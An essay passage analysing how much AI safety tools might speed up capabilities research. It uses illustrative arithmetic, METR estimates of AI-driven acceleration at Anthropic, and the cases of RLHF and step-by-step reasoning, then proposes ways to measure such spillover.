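If a tool makes capabilities research faster by some fraction from now on, it brings a milestone forward by

days gained = days remaining × increase / (1 + increase)

The table applies this to a milestone three years away, and to the same milestone if companies double their pace for other reasons and would reach it in 18 months. The increases are invented.

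| Increase in speed from the tool | Milestone three years away | Milestone 18 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 day | About half a day |
| 1% | 11 days | 5 days |
| 5% | 52 days | 26 days |
| 10% | 100 days | 50 days |

A tool therefore shortens the remaining time by fewer days when progress is already fast, although people with only 18 months left may value each day more.

METR's estimate gives a sense of how large a 5% increase would be. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 1 and its present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, then AI adds 0.8. Raising the present pace by 5% would add another 0.1, an eighth as much. On Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, it would be more than a fifth of what AI adds. A better test for sycophancy is very unlikely to speed up a capabilities team by 5%, but a much better general research agent might. An increase of 0.1% seems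 more plausible for a tool that does one narrow safety task, and that would be a four-hundredth of the 0.8 that AI already adds.

These figures assume that without the tool the company would never have had anything similar. If the company would have built an equally good tool itself six months later, the 5% increase matters only during those six months and brings the milestone forward by about nine days instead of 52.

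Feedback would instead make the effect larger, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. If each gain produced a further gain half its size, an initial 0.1% would eventually become 0.2%. If each further gain were 90% as large as the last, the total would reach 1%, and the milestone would arrive up to 11 days early instead of one. At 100% or more, the acceleration would sustain itself. We can't tell from METR's figure of 2 which case applies, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

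### Outside tools, open releases and internal systems

The same tool can have very different effects depending on who builds it and who can use it.

An independent researcher usually builds on models that a company has already released. By October 2026, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any available to the public, according to Rodriguez. A company in that position has no use for the researcher's model and could gain only from the method. It would gain almost nothing from a convenient way to search alignment papers, but it could copy a way to train models to reason better about messy questions and apply it to stronger models with far more compute. An independent researcher might also advance the best freely downloadable models, which are easier to improve than the leading companies' models and could be dangerous too.

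An open release reaches developers who are further behind and have more to gain. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. It said its redactions to METR's report removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Yet Anthropic published the code for its automated alignment researchers, and presumably thought it would help rivals much less than the redacted material would. McCandlish also called the redacted material commercially sensitive, so the redactions are only weak evidence about the danger.

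A safety tool could add most as part of a company's internal system, because it runs on the best models and the capabilities team works in the same building. But most such tools would give capabilities researchers nothing new, since they already have equivalent coding agents. The exception would be a tool that did something those agents can't. METR cautioned that AI wasn't yet able to make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If a safety team found out how to make agents reliably do long, poorly defined research projects without supervision, it would give the capabilities team an ability it lacked.

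### Whether a small effort has a small effect

Paul Christiano expects little spillover because few people work on safety and they aren't trying to speed up AI. This assumes that effects are roughly proportional to effort. Two cases from well before companies automated much of their research suggest that this isn't always true.

The first is RLHF, which Christiano helped invent while he worked on safety at OpenAI. Rob Wiblin, introducing lectures that Christiano gave in late 2026, calls RLHF "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". If that is right, a few safety researchers contributed to the product that led much of the world to invest in AI.

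Christiano defended the work in 2023. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Conjecture's warning that small contributions add up applies to this kind of argument too. Other critics say that even if RLHF made models only slightly better, a chatbot that people enjoyed using may have brought in investment years before a clumsier one would have.

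The disagreement is about how much longer a product as popular as ChatGPT would have taken to appear without RLHF. The delay might have been a few months if imitation was nearly as good, but it could have been much longer if the small improvement from RLHF was what made the chatbot popular. Nobody can test this, but the case shows that the number of safety researchers doesn't set an upper limit on how much they contribute to AI progress.

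Step-by-step prompting is a more extreme example of a small idea with a large effect. Companies later trained their models to reason step by step. Epoch AI analyzed several measures of AI progress and found that these reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by improvement roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. Other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

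Only part of this is due to the prompt. Companies also spent heavily on the reinforcement learning that turned it into a new kind of model. The trick was so simple that others would probably have found it soon, and it didn't come specifically from safety research. It is good evidence that a simple idea can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that safety work produces many such ideas.

If a few ideas account for most of the effect, a typical project is a poor guide to the effect of the whole field. Suppose that one in every 1,000 safety projects speeds up capabilities research by 5% and the rest do nothing. If a milestone is three years away, 1,000 projects together bring it forward by 52 days, an average of a little over an hour each. A researcher deciding whether to start one project can reasonably ignore an hour, but a foundation that funds hundreds has more reason to ask which ones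 resemble RLHF. The benefits of safety research may be just as uneven, so a rule that blocked every unusual project could also block the most valuable ones.

### The charge of inconsistency

The LessWrong critic of speeding up safety-relevant skills thinks some people dismiss spillover into capabilities too easily. They call work on conceptual reasoning tractable and neglected, but when asked whether it would also advance capabilities, they answer that companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. The critic argues that if the work is tractable and the skills overlap, it is itself an easy improvement to capabilities, so some must remain. If the work is not tractable, the project does no harm but wastes money. Anyone who denies the overlap has to show that the skill stays narrow, which the critic doubts is possible.

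The claim that no easy gains remain also looks weak for other reasons. METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and one employee described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

The overlap between safety and capabilities research is a matter of degree. If companies have neglected conceptual reasoning, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect, large gains in that skill may still be possible, even though companies have worked hard on coding. And if safety research depends on the skill much more than capabilities research does, an easy improvement for safety can add little to capabilities. Nobody has measured how much each field depends on it.

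Defenders sometimes add that companies will improve these skills soon anyway. This reduces the harm, but it reduces the benefit equally. If a company would have had a tool six months later, safety researchers also gain only six months from it. Discounting the harm but not the benefit is therefore inconsistent. This criticism doesn't apply to people who only use existing models on safety problems, and without their work the models might have done no safety research at all.

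### Evidence about the size of the effect

Studies of a whole company's progress can't show how much a single safety tool would add. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to reveal whether one tool added 5%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

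A company could test a tool directly by giving it to randomly chosen capabilities projects and comparing their progress with that of other projects on the same budget. The other projects should keep their usual AI tools, so that the comparison measures what the safety tool adds to them. If project results typically varied by 20% for unrelated reasons, the company would need about 250 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5% difference. That is feasible for short experiments run by agents, but not for projects that last months.

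Measuring past spillovers requires a different method. RLHF is famous because it turned out to matter, so it can't show how often safety work has spillovers. Researchers could instead take every safety paper from one year and ask developers which ones they used, how much they gained, and whether their own staff already had the same idea. Internal records would sometimes show how much later a company would have found the idea itself. Christiano's view would look much stronger if most useful findings were only weeks ahead of the companies' own work, while even a few that were years ahead would support his critics.

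Only the companies have these records, and their summaries aren't a good substitute. METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. METR later said the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The independent evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could ask for the data on individual tools. They would also need permission to publish a number, even if the company kept the method secret.
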